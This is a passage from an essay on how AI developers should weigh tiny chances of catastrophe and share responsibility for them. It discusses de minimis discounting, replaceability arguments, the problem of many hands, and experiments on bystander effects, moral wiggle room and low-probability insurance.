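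The same choice arises for a single AI model. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million of the world's eight billion people, each person's chance of dying from it is about 1 in 80 million. A regulator who applied the one-in-a-million limit to each person could ignore the model. Yet the expected number of deaths is 100, and the chance of the disaster is a hundred times the limit.

Kosonen finds a similar problem in how people divide up outcomes. A developer could split a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe into 1,000 ways it could happen, each with a 1 in 10 million chance, and then ignore them one at a time. A cut-off for ignoring small chances therefore needs a principled way to decide what counts as one outcome. Kosonen argues that the most natural way, grouping outcomes by how good or bad they are, leads to other irrational choices.

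Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that a strict cut-off leaves no reason to take a free precaution. In their example, two playground paints are identical except that one very slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. If that risk is below the cut-off, the rule ranks the paints as equally good, which is plainly wrong. Kosonen's version of discounting avoids this by letting tiny probabilities break ties. It would require a developer to run a free test, but not one that cost a dollar.

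Kosonen's strongest case against discounting closely resembles the situation of small developers. In it, many asteroids are heading for Earth. Each has only a tiny chance of hitting, but one of them probably will. Many operators each have a defence system that can stop one asteroid at a small cost. If they all follow the rule of ignoring tiny chances, none of them acts and the Earth is almost certainly hit, which is a disaster by the rule's own standards.

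A defender of discounting can reply that people should consider whether their combined chance of making a difference is negligible. Monton and Nicholas Smith make a similar point about one person's choices over time, arguing that someone who takes the same small risk every day should judge the whole series. Kosonen extends the idea to choices by different people and calls it "collective difference-making". Under this rule, 1,000 developers who each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe would have to consider their combined chance of about 9.5%.

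But collective difference-making has odd consequences. An operator facing a single asteroid may ignore it if nobody else faces one, but must act if thousands of strangers do, although the asteroid and the effort needed to stop it are the same. The view also requires deciding whose choices count. And as Kosonen points out, the small chances must be independent. If a vast number of people meet the same mugger, either he has magical powers or he doesn't, so their combined chance is no greater than one person's. Likewise, if the cut-off is 1 in 1,000, a thousand developers could ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster that came from a base model they all shared, but not if each had an unrelated model with its own 1 in 10,000 chance. Under the expected-value rule, a developer doesn't need to count the others in either case.

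Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, answer two defenders, Aven and Seif, who consider the principle a useful perspective for handling risk in practice. Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, defends a version whose threshold depends on how abnormal an outcome would be, given the evidence, rather than how probable it is. Abnormality doesn't add up as probabilities do, so a thousand abnormal outcomes can all stay below the threshold. This makes the rule more consistent, but people who rely on it can still suffer a disaster if one of those outcomes is likely to happen.

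### If someone else would do it anyway

The replaceability argument can excuse even an act that is certain to contribute to harm. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover notes that the same argument would excuse a hired killer. Few people accept it in that case, but those who judge acts by their consequences find it hard to refute.

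Part of the argument is sound. In one of Parfit's examples, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. If four others are already going, a fifth person should go elsewhere and save ten other people, because the miners will live without their help. If the fifth person joined the four without considering what they would do, the ten would die.

Glover thinks that asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help much. It would be terrible if everyone worked on chemical weapons, but the scientist proposes only that people take such jobs when someone equally able would otherwise take them. If everyone did that, the result would be no worse than if they refused.

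A better reply is that others may not step in. Kuhn points out in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some firms hire every qualified person they can find, so someone who turns down a job there leaves the firm with one fewer employee. For a developer, the benefit of holding back depends on how likely another developer is to take the same risk. A release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss has an expected loss of $1 billion. If there is a 99% chance that another developer would create the same risk anyway, holding back still reduces the expected loss by $10 million.

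A developer can discount a risk on the grounds that a rival would create it anyway only if the rival would create the same risk. If a chemistry team publishes instructions that a rival was about to publish, the same risk might have arisen anyway. But if two developers release different models with independent chances of going wrong, both releases add to the total risk. A rival's existence also doesn't justify skipping tests on a model that a developer is going to release anyway.

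Even if another developer is certain to release a similar model, it may do so later. Suppose that having such a model in public use creates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a $10 trillion loss. Delaying its release by a week then avoids an expected loss of about $19 million, before counting the benefit of any defences people build in the meantime. The delay loses most of its value if the danger comes from a discovery that can't be undone, because the same harm would then happen a week later.

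Glover himself replies by pointing to the side effects of refusing. The scientist who refuses the job can do useful research instead, which the person who takes it might not have done. A refusal on principle may influence colleagues, and the scientist can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover gives special attention to what he calls spirals, in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. For example, when people sell a currency, confidence falls and more people sell. Similarly, a developer that releases a model without testing it may make the next developer more comfortable doing the same. But Glover admits that side effects don't always make refusing the better choice. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do less harm overall by taking the job.

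Some people would refuse anyway, because they don't want to contribute to the harm. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not with his help. Glover objects that a person who follows it when refusing makes things worse puts their own innocence ahead of other people's welfare.

### Acts that seem to make no difference

A different excuse is that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong considers taking a Sunday drive for fun in a car that uses a lot of fuel. The harms of climate change will occur whether or not he goes, and his drive could not cause them by itself. He tries a series of moral principles, finds none that forbids the drive, and concludes that his duty is to press governments to act.

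Glover answers this kind of excuse with a story about a hundred armed bandits and a hundred villagers. Each bandit steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits then begin to have moral doubts, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but all of them go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which he calls the principle of divisibility. In Parfit's version, each of a thousand torturers increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Parfit thinks the safest explanation of why they act wrongly is that they belong to a group that together causes great suffering. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts Parfit's conclusion that imperceptible effects matter but finds his arguments for it "highly questionable".

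Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) replies that most such acts have a small chance of making a large difference. If a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25, 24 customers out of 25 change nothing, while one triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know which one they are has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, or one death on average. Mark Budolfson objected in 2019 that real supply chains contain waste and spare stock, which absorb small changes in demand. The chance of triggering an order may therefore be far below 1 in 25, in which case the expected effect of a purchase is much smaller than the average effect per purchase.

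Julia Nefsky rejects the assumption that an act must have a chance of making a difference in order to help. On her view, as Kosonen describes it, a vote can help to elect the better candidate even if it almost certainly won't change the outcome. While it is still undecided whether enough people will vote for that candidate, each vote contributes causally to the result.

The chemistry team has a small chance of causing the whole harm, so most of this debate isn't about its situation. Sinnott-Armstrong can say that his drive alone would never cause a climate disaster, but the team's model might be the one that somebody uses to make a nerve agent. Parfit similarly notes that one can plausibly say that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but not that a very small chance is no chance. Nefsky also writes that a case where each person might trigger the result alone, whatever others did, would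 not be the kind of collective harm case that concerns her.

Kagan's reply applies only if small chances count. Someone who ignores chances below some cut-off can't use the reply when the chance of triggering the harm is below that cut-off, as Kosonen points out about voting. Budolfson's objection suggests that the average chance across many developers may be far from any one developer's own.

The arguments about small shares matter more for gradual harms. In AI Impacts' example, hiring an AI lawyer adds slightly to a loss of human power that may be happening anyway. Under divisibility, each customer's share would count, and Nefsky could argue that a customer who hires a human lawyer helps to prevent the loss.

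### What a 1 in 10,000 chance would require

The firm in the earlier example has $10 million in assets and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths. The expected-value rule requires it to run the $20,000 test that would halve the risk. If the firm can't make the model safer, it should release the model only if the expected benefits exceed the expected loss of 100 lives, or $1 billion. Those benefits can include a small chance of something very good, such as safety research that prevents a different catastrophe.

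This firm's chance of causing a catastrophe equals Buffon's cut-off and is well above Condorcet's and Monton's, so under either of those lower cut-offs it must weigh the risk in full. Under a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, it could skip the test, unless it also had to consider other developers with independent risks. The replaceability argument might justify releasing the model if a rival were almost certain to create the same danger just as soon, but the firm would still have to consider whether testing could make its own release safer.

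One objection is that taking every tiny chance of disaster into account demands too much. Nobody could publish a chemistry textbook without first studying whether it might help a poisoner, and a small firm might have to give up its only product because of something that will almost certainly never happen. Expected-value reasoning partly resolves the worry about endless study, because the time and money spent studying a risk also count in the calculation.

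The objection about the firm's sacrifice is harder to dismiss. Many people think that morality allows them to keep their careers and savings even when giving them up would do more good for strangers. But that permission usually covers declining to help, and the firm would be exposing strangers to a danger of its own making. A driver who can't afford to repair the brakes still isn't permitted to drive. The objection has more force when the precaution would cost the firm everything and remove only a little of the risk, but very little when the firm can halve an expected loss of 100 lives for $20,000.

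## Who is responsible when many people contribute

The firm that could halve an expected loss of 100 lives for $20,000 knows its own chance of doing harm and can reduce it without anyone's help. Responsibility is less clear when several people contribute to a model. If one person collects the data and others train the model, modify it or build a product on it, each of them could plausibly blame the rest after a disaster.

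Political theorists first described this difficulty in government. Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. People usually blame whoever is at the top or the whole organisation, but Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official caused, and whether they acted freely and knowingly.

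Thompson (2017) concedes in *Designing Responsibility* that after an oil spill or a financial crisis, investigators using this method may find everyone who made a mistake and still conclude that the harm far exceeds what they can fairly blame on those people. Glover's principle of divisibility implies no such gap, since the bandits' shares of the blame add up to the whole harm.

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem more strictly. According to a review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, they say it occurs when it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any of its members responsible. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described something similar in 1970. His four kinds of group liability include "collective, nondistributive fault", according to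 the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*.

The two definitions imply different remedies. Better records would help if somebody is to blame and nobody can tell who, but if no member is to blame, they would only confirm it. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility is insufficient in principle.

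### From government to machine learning

Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* applied the problem to software and described four barriers to holding anyone accountable when a computer system does harm. One is many hands, since programmers in different companies write different parts of a system. Another is that developers treat bugs as inevitable. People also blame the computer instead of whoever built it or chose to use it. Finally, companies claim ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for it.

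Nissenbaum and three co-authors returned to these barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). In machine learning, different people may define the task, choose the data, train and compare many versions of a model, and monitor the one they deploy. Many developers start from a base model that is itself the work of many hands, so the problem repeats at every layer.

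Errors are also easier to excuse because even a good model makes some. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. Its engineers can dismiss each missed tumour as part of the expected 6%, even though people chose to use a system with that error rate. A developer whose model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons could say the same about the one answer that led to a disaster. Companies can also blame the user, as has happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

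Cooper and colleagues don't think these barriers are permanent. Many researchers came to expect one another to correct discrimination by AI systems, though they could have dismissed it as a bug or an unavoidable feature of the technology. That success may be hard to repeat for catastrophes, because researchers can measure discrimination across thousands of decisions, while developers may get no series of small catastrophes to learn from.

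Responsibility can also get lost inside a single company. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) point out that engineers may see their job as making one product work safely and expect managers to consider its wider effects, while the managers may think their duty is to produce revenue.

### What it takes to blame one person

Philosophers usually hold that someone can be blamed for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Blaming them for a harm also requires that they contributed to it and did something wrong.

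In a teaching example from TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands*, a fire brigade adopts outfits made of a promising new material, which becomes carcinogenic when it touches washing powder. An employee dies of cancer. Four people contributed to the death, including the director who hired the designer and the person in charge of cleaning the outfits, but none of them can be held responsible.

Suppose a chemist compiles published papers on pesticides and posts the collection online. A laboratory uses it, along with much other data, to train an open-weight model that refuses questions about weapons. A volunteer finds that the model also refuses ordinary questions about insecticides, so he removes the refusals and publishes the modified model. A firm then sells access to his version as a study aid for chemistry students. One customer uses it to make a nerve agent and kills thousands of people.

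The customer is a murderer, so at least one person is to blame. But each of the four who supplied him can deny one of the conditions:

| Contributor | Excuse | Condition it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset author | "I couldn't have known that anyone would use the papers for this." | Knowledge |
| Laboratory | "Once the weights were public, we couldn't stop people changing them." | Control |
| Volunteer | "Somebody else would have removed the refusals." | Causal contribution |
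| Firm | "We took the same care as every other firm." | Wrongdoing |

The dataset author has the best excuse. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse unless it is deliberate or negligent. An official can't plead ignorance if mistakes of that kind were probable, even if the official couldn't have foreseen the particular act that did the harm. A nerve agent was not a probable result of collecting papers on pesticides. Her causal contribution is also doubtful, because the model might have learned the same chemistry from the laboratory's other data.

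Thompson adds that the standard for negligence should depend partly on how much the possible outcome matters to society. When the outcome is a mass killing, even a one-in-a-million chance might make it negligent not to investigate. Almost every small developer could plead ignorance if only probable harms counted, but under this standard an honest belief that the chance was negligible would excuse only a developer who had taken reasonable trouble to check. However, van de Poel and Sand note that people may be unable to discover some risks of new technologies, including AI, until after they have occurred.

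The laboratory's excuse is weaker. It lost control of the model when it published the weights, but it chose to publish them and could have expected somebody to remove the refusals. Thompson says that officials who claim they had no choice usually mean that they didn't choose which options they had. Regulators may have had to allow deep-water drilling, for instance, but they could still have made oil companies invest more in safety. Similarly, the laboratory could have left dangerous material out of its training data, or tested what the model could do without the refusals.

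The volunteer is using the replaceability argument. Thompson replies that if this excuse clears one person, it also clears the next person who would have done the same thing, and so on until nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if, without any other sufficient act, the outcome would have depended on it. Suppose two volunteers published versions without refusals on the same day, and the firm could have used either. Neither version was necessary, but each would have been if the other had not existed, so both volunteers count as causes. Each may still be right that holding back alone would have saved nobody.

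Whether the firm did wrong depends on what care it owed. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, studied AI in systems whose failure can injure people, such as self-driving cars. They found limited consensus on good practice for developing safe machine learning. Someone who diligently follows accepted guidelines has a good legal defence, but where there are none, it is hard to show that anyone fell short of the care they owed.

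The laboratory and the volunteer therefore probably deserve some blame, and perhaps the firm does too. That makes this a many-hands case in Thompson's sense but not in van de Poel's. It would fit van de Poel's stricter definition if everyone had run reasonable tests and the volunteer's version had become dangerous only when the firm connected it to a search engine for chemical suppliers. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe such failures, in which each choice was reasonable on its own and nobody is fully morally responsible. It is doubtful whether even the group is responsible, since its four members never met and had no way to decide anything together.

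### Duties that do not depend on blame

Someone can have a duty to prevent a harm without being to blame for it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that van de Poel and his co-authors distinguish five meanings of responsibility. Accountability, blameworthiness and liability concern what has already happened. Obligation concerns what a person ought to bring about, and virtue is the readiness to take on such obligations and judge them well. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* points out that the problem of many hands can affect responsibility both for past harms and for future action. People may be unable to say who caused a harm, or who should act when a task needs many people.

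Someone can have a duty to fix a problem without being to blame for it, because the duty can rest on other grounds. *Pharmaceutical Pollution from Human Use and the Polluter Pays Principle* is about who should deal with medicines that end up in rivers and lakes. Drug companies, doctors, patients and the operators of water treatment plants are all candidates. The usual reasons for choosing someone are that they were at fault, contributed to the problem, belong to the affected community or have the capacity to fix it. A treatment plant operator that never produced or used any medicine could have a duty to remove it because it is able to.

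In the revised example, nobody is to blame for failing to foresee what the model could do with a supplier search. But only the firm could test the finished product, which is a good reason to give firms like it that duty. People who don't know what a product can do have a reason to investigate before a disaster, even if their ignorance may excuse them afterward. Assigning the duty in advance also doesn't require proving who caused a harm.

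Capacity alone doesn't determine who should act. The reviewer of van de Poel's book objects that whoever is best placed to do something may have something more valuable to do. For example, the laboratory might be better than the firm at testing the study aid, but its testers might prevent more harm by working on the laboratory's next model.

Thompson proposes that an organisation or a government appoint overseers in advance to look for dangerous weaknesses in how the organisation works, and to correct them or recommend changes. The overseers should be independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because much of the knowledge comes from friendly insiders. If they neglect the job, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the disaster.

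### Four answers for a project without managers

Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have proposed several ways to assign responsibility among many contributors. A volunteer project is a hard case for these proposals. Suppose forty people, who know one another only by username, maintain an open-weight chemistry model. Anyone can propose a change, and a program accepts any change that passes automatic tests, none of which concerns weapons. The project has no managers or money and is not a legal entity. One of its releases helps somebody make a nerve agent.

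In *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2010), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that anyone who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for it in some form. His example is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. The essay *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that each airman is accountable for the firestorm even if his own bombs did not change the number of deaths. He owes a response, such as regret or self-scrutiny, that someone who stayed home in Iowa does not.

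On this view, all forty volunteers are accountable for what they publish together, including one who only corrected the spelling in the instructions. The spelling corrector may owe much less than the person who trained the model, since Kutz's principle sets only a threshold for accountability. Unlike the airmen, who meant to bomb Dresden, the volunteers didn't mean to help anyone make a nerve agent. Kutz's principle applies to them most clearly if publishing an untested model was already wrong. It doesn't apply to a thousand developers who share no project.

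Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would blame people who knowingly participate in a collective harm, even if their contribution has no effect. That could include developers who have no connection to one another but know that careless releases add up to a serious danger. It would not obviously include a developer who sincerely believes that its own releases add nothing to the danger.

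Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act together. In her best-known case, passengers in a subway car watch one man attack another, though they could have saved the victim by acting together. Schmid argues that strangers like these deserve blame if they have the right kind of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. In *The limits of joint duties* (2014), Schwenkenbecher adds that an unorganised group is not itself an agent, because it has no established way of making decisions, but its members may still be able to act jointly.

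A duty to organise suits the volunteer project because its members already work together and can change what their program accepts. Any member could send a message proposing that two people check whether each release could help someone with weapons. Held's view doesn't determine who should send it, so each member might wait for another, as in Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma. But sending a message takes so little effort that waiting for someone else is a poor excuse. The thousand unconnected developers have a better excuse, because they have no obvious joint plan and no common place to agree on one.

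Engineers can instead give each person a defined role. Ryan and colleagues draw diagrams of statements in the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", where an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. They link each role to its tasks and resources, then look for problems such as duties assigned to nobody or to two people. They tried the method on a fatal self-driving car collision in Tempe, Arizona, and on an AI system that predicts complications of diabetes. One aim is to stop the human operator from becoming a "liability sink" who is blamed for developers' decisions.

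A diagram of the volunteer project would quickly show that nobody has the job of testing whether the AI helps with weapons, but nobody has the authority to appoint a tester or replace one who does nothing. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises a similar difficulty about automated cars. When networks without a clear hierarchy develop the parts, it is hard to determine in advance who is in command. The forty volunteers could still create the testing role, so the diagram would be most useful to members who had already accepted a duty to organise.

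Reed and colleagues propose that regulators consider each party's contribution to a risk, along with its knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. They write about regulated activities such as banking, where the business using the AI would remain primarily responsible. Other parties also matter because no party understands the whole process from development to use. The original developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it. Those who adapt the model are often smaller and less skilled, while the business using it understands the use but may not know the weaknesses.

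Among the forty volunteers, these criteria would rightly assign more responsibility to whoever trained the model than to whoever corrected the spelling. But a regulator would first have to find the people behind the usernames. Reed and colleagues also suggest that businesses could use contracts to get information and promises from their suppliers, though this project signs no contracts. In practice, a firm that built a product on the model would carry most of the responsibility, unless the killer downloaded the model directly, in which case no such firm would be involved.

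Judging responsibility by what people knew can also reward them for not looking. Reed and colleagues warn that a business that barely monitors its AI can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that monitors it closely collects evidence against itself. Likewise, a project that never ran a test would know less and seem less to blame. Regulators could avoid this by considering what a developer should have found out as well as what it knew.

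### Whether shared responsibility protects the powerful

When no one has settled who is responsible for what, companies can easily blame one another. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, studied chains of AI suppliers. An update to a base model can introduce an error into a product without the seller knowing or being able to reverse it. The seller may blame the update, and the supplier may blame the way the seller used the model. Anyone the product harms may be sent from one support desk to the next, in what Hopkins and colleagues call a "nobody's fault" environment.

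They argue that confusion about who is responsible benefits the powerful. A handful of companies control most of the computing capacity and the most advanced models, and can impose contracts that disclaim responsibility. These companies benefit when little responsibility is expected of them, while others are exposed to serious, even existential, risk.

One objection to giving everyone a duty is that if dataset authors, volunteers, firms and users are all responsible, a leading laboratory can present itself as one contributor among thousands. Thompson describes something similar in the official investigation of the attacks of September 11, 2001. The commission deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said that naming them would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson understands the political reasons for this choice but thinks it had serious drawbacks. He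 also warns that people are unlikely to act when everyone is responsible.

The objection is convincing if responsibility is divided equally, but duties can be unequal. If they depend on capacity, a leading laboratory has a duty to do far more testing than a chemist who compiles papers. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent a harm. A smaller causal role also does not always mean less blame. In Thompson's example, an oil executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig, but still be one of its most important causes if he neglected his duty.

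Placing every duty on the laboratory, however, would excuse the volunteer who removed the refusals. He knew exactly what he was changing and could have avoided it simply by leaving the model alone. He might reasonably be expected to find out what the refusals prevented before removing them, and to tell users what he had changed. This duty wouldn't reduce the laboratory's, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided. If two guards each leave a different gate open and a prisoner needs both to escape, neither guard is excused by what the other did.

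## Experiments on shared responsibility and rare risks

A developer may neglect a clear duty to test its model because many others share that duty. Researchers can find out whether sharing causes the neglect by running experiments that put similar people in different situations and compare how they behave.

### Waiting for somebody else

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked 72 students at New York University to discuss college life over an intercom, each alone in a room. The other voices they heard were all recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to choke and beg for help. Some students believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four more students were listening.

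Of the students who thought they were alone with the victim, 85% reported the seizure before his voice cut out. This fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were. The average time to respond rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. The percentages are rough because the groups were small, with only 13 students each in the first and last.

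The students who did nothing didn't seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Those who believed others were listening said this hadn't affected what they did, although the results suggest it had. Developers who say in an interview that other people's responsibilities don't affect how careful they are could be just as mistaken.

Group size affected the victim's chance of getting help much less than it affected each student's chance of helping. If five people each have a 31% chance of reporting a seizure, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%, which is almost the same as for one person alone. The main harm is delay. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a lone bystander would have helped about half the time, and a group of five not at all.

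One report is enough to get help for someone having a seizure, but AI safety may require every developer to be careful, because a single careless release might cause a catastrophe. Suppose safety required five people to act, each independently of the others. If each has an 85% chance of acting, as the lone students did, all five act 44% of the time. If each has a 31% chance, all five act only 0.3% of the time. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore much more harmful when safety depends on everyone's care than when one careful person can protect the rest.

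*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) later confirmed the effect by combining 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller when people saw the situation as dangerous and when the bystanders knew one another.

In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help her, but only 6% of those sitting with someone else did. When he was large and brutish, 44% of those sitting alone and 40% of those sitting with someone else went to help.

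This exception may not lead developers to take more care when the possible harm is a catastrophe. Fischer and colleagues explain it by how quickly and clearly people recognise a dangerous emergency, which makes them more aroused and more willing to help. A dangerous model doesn't look like an emergency on the day of its release, because the chemistry team would see only some files uploading, and any victims would come later.

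Observations outside the laboratory are more encouraging still. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by about 1.1.

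This doesn't contradict the seizure experiment, because the two studies measure different things. An average of 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most people did nothing even though somebody usually helped. The bystanders could also see the fight and each other. Thousands of small developers usually can't see whether anybody else has tested a model, so they are more like the students with their intercoms.

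### When one person is enough to cause the harm

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people, mostly undergraduates, €10 each to agree to the killing of mice. In one condition, each person decided alone about one mouse. In the other, eight people decided at the same time about eight mice, and all eight mice died if even one person took the money. Laboratories had bred these mice for research and would otherwise have gassed them, but participants learned this only afterwards.

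The share of people who chose the money and the killing was 46.0% alone and 58.6% in groups, and every group killed its mice. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is only narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer, or €120 for a group of eight. The share of people who kept €10 for themselves rose from 39.7% alone to 58.3% in groups, which is stronger evidence (*p* = 0.004).

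The rule that one person could have all the mice killed caused far more deaths than the change in behaviour did. If eight people had each behaved as people did alone, all eight would have refused the money only 0.54^8, or 0.7%, of the time, so nearly every group would have killed its mice even without diffusion of responsibility. Likewise, in the unilateralist's curse, one mistaken developer is enough to release a dangerous model, however conscientious the others are.

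Falk and colleagues explain the change in behaviour by each person's chance of being pivotal, meaning the chance that their own choice decides the outcome. Let *m* be the amount of money at which a person values the lives of the eight mice, and *q* the chance that the other seven all refuse. Refusing saves the mice only with probability *q*, so somebody who cares about consequences takes the €10 when

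*q* × *m* < €10.

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the others will all refuse will therefore take the money unless they value the mice at more than €100. As this predicts, people who thought their choice was less likely to decide the outcome took the money more often. But 17.9% of those who were certain that their choice would make no difference still turned down the money.

People also became more selfish as they learned how others behaved. After the first round of the charity experiment, participants found out whether their group had lost its donation, and then chose again. The share who took the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points in groups, but by less than one point among people deciding alone. In another version, people took turns and could see the earlier choices. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, almost everybody after them took the money.

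Participants had overestimated their influence. In the first round of the charity experiment, the chance that seven randomly chosen people would all give up the money was about 0.2%, but most participants believed it was much higher. Better information could therefore reduce restraint. A developer willing to hold back a model has less reason to do so once it learns how many rivals are ready to release the same one.

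These experiments are good evidence that people act on the replaceability argument, but weaker evidence about developers who think their own models are almost certainly safe. The group participants who took the money were mostly right that refusing wouldn't have saved the mice, whereas a developer can lower its own model's risk by testing it, whatever other developers do.

### Choosing not to find out

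People can also avoid feeling responsible by not learning what their choices do. In a dictator game, one participant decides how much money they and another person receive. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, used a version with only two options and let some participants leave the effect on the other person uncertain. These participants behaved significantly less generously. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the test under double-blind conditions and confirmed the result. Participants could learn the other person's payoff for free by clicking a button, but they chose not to, and fair behaviour declined.

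A developer could arrive at a low estimate of its own chance of causing harm in a similar way. If the chemistry team never tests whether its model helps with nerve agents, it can go on believing that the model doesn't. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* adds that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it, which could happen among members of a volunteer project.

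But running a safety test takes much more than a click. A team that skips a $20,000 test may not have the money, so its ignorance isn't good evidence that it prefers not to know. People also don't always believe what suits them. Falk and colleagues asked 87 outsiders to estimate how likely a member of a group in the charity experiment was to be pivotal. On average, their estimates were about the same as those of the people who had money to gain.

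### Risks small enough to dismiss

Insurance experiments test whether people ignore small chances even when the loss would be their own. Slovic and colleagues' *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) describes laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Standard economic theory predicts the opposite, since people can least afford large losses. One of two explanations discussed in the paper is that people refuse to protect themselves against losses whose probability is below some threshold. Theil's *To Insure or not to Insure?* reports that later studies found a somewhat weaker effect.

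McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, found that people differ too much for everybody to have such a threshold. If everybody did, nearly all small developers would neglect unlikely catastrophes. Participants bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss whose probability ranged from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of four cents.

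The split remained when the loss rose to $40, and McClelland and colleagues found that it lasted through 50 rounds. They conclude that people tend either to dismiss unlikely dangers or to worry too much about them. The average response would therefore describe hardly anyone. Among 1,000 developers with the same small risk, some might spend nothing on safety and others might spend more than the risk justifies. The worriers' extra spending wouldn't make the dismissive developers' releases safer.

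Larger losses produce a similar pattern. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with large sums and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous instead of exact, fewer people paid nothing and the rest were willing to pay more. No developer knows its exact chance of causing a catastrophe, so developers may dismiss the danger less often than experiments with exact probabilities suggest.

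It might also help to show people the chance of a loss over a longer period. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) discusses this approach. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has about a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years, and people who see the larger figure may be more willing to buy insurance, though it is less clear that the effect lasts. A developer that plans 50 releases, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, could likewise consider the total chance of about 0.5%.

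The insurance buyers in these experiments were all protecting their own money. Someone who pays a fair price to avoid a 1% chance of losing $40 may still pay nothing to protect strangers from the same chance. The experiments isolate one reason for neglect, and a real developer would have another, because most of the loss falls on others.

### Learning from harmless releases

People who learn about rare events from experience tend to act as if those events were less likely than they are, whereas people who read the odds tend to give rare events too much weight. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, contrasts reading a weather forecast or a drug leaflet with deciding whether to back up a hard drive or cross a busy street, where nobody supplies the odds and people have to rely on what has happened to them before.

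For example, people might choose repeatedly between losing one point for certain and taking a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20 points. The average loss is the same. At first they tend to prefer the certain loss, but within five rounds of seeing the results they switch to the gamble, where they usually lose nothing.

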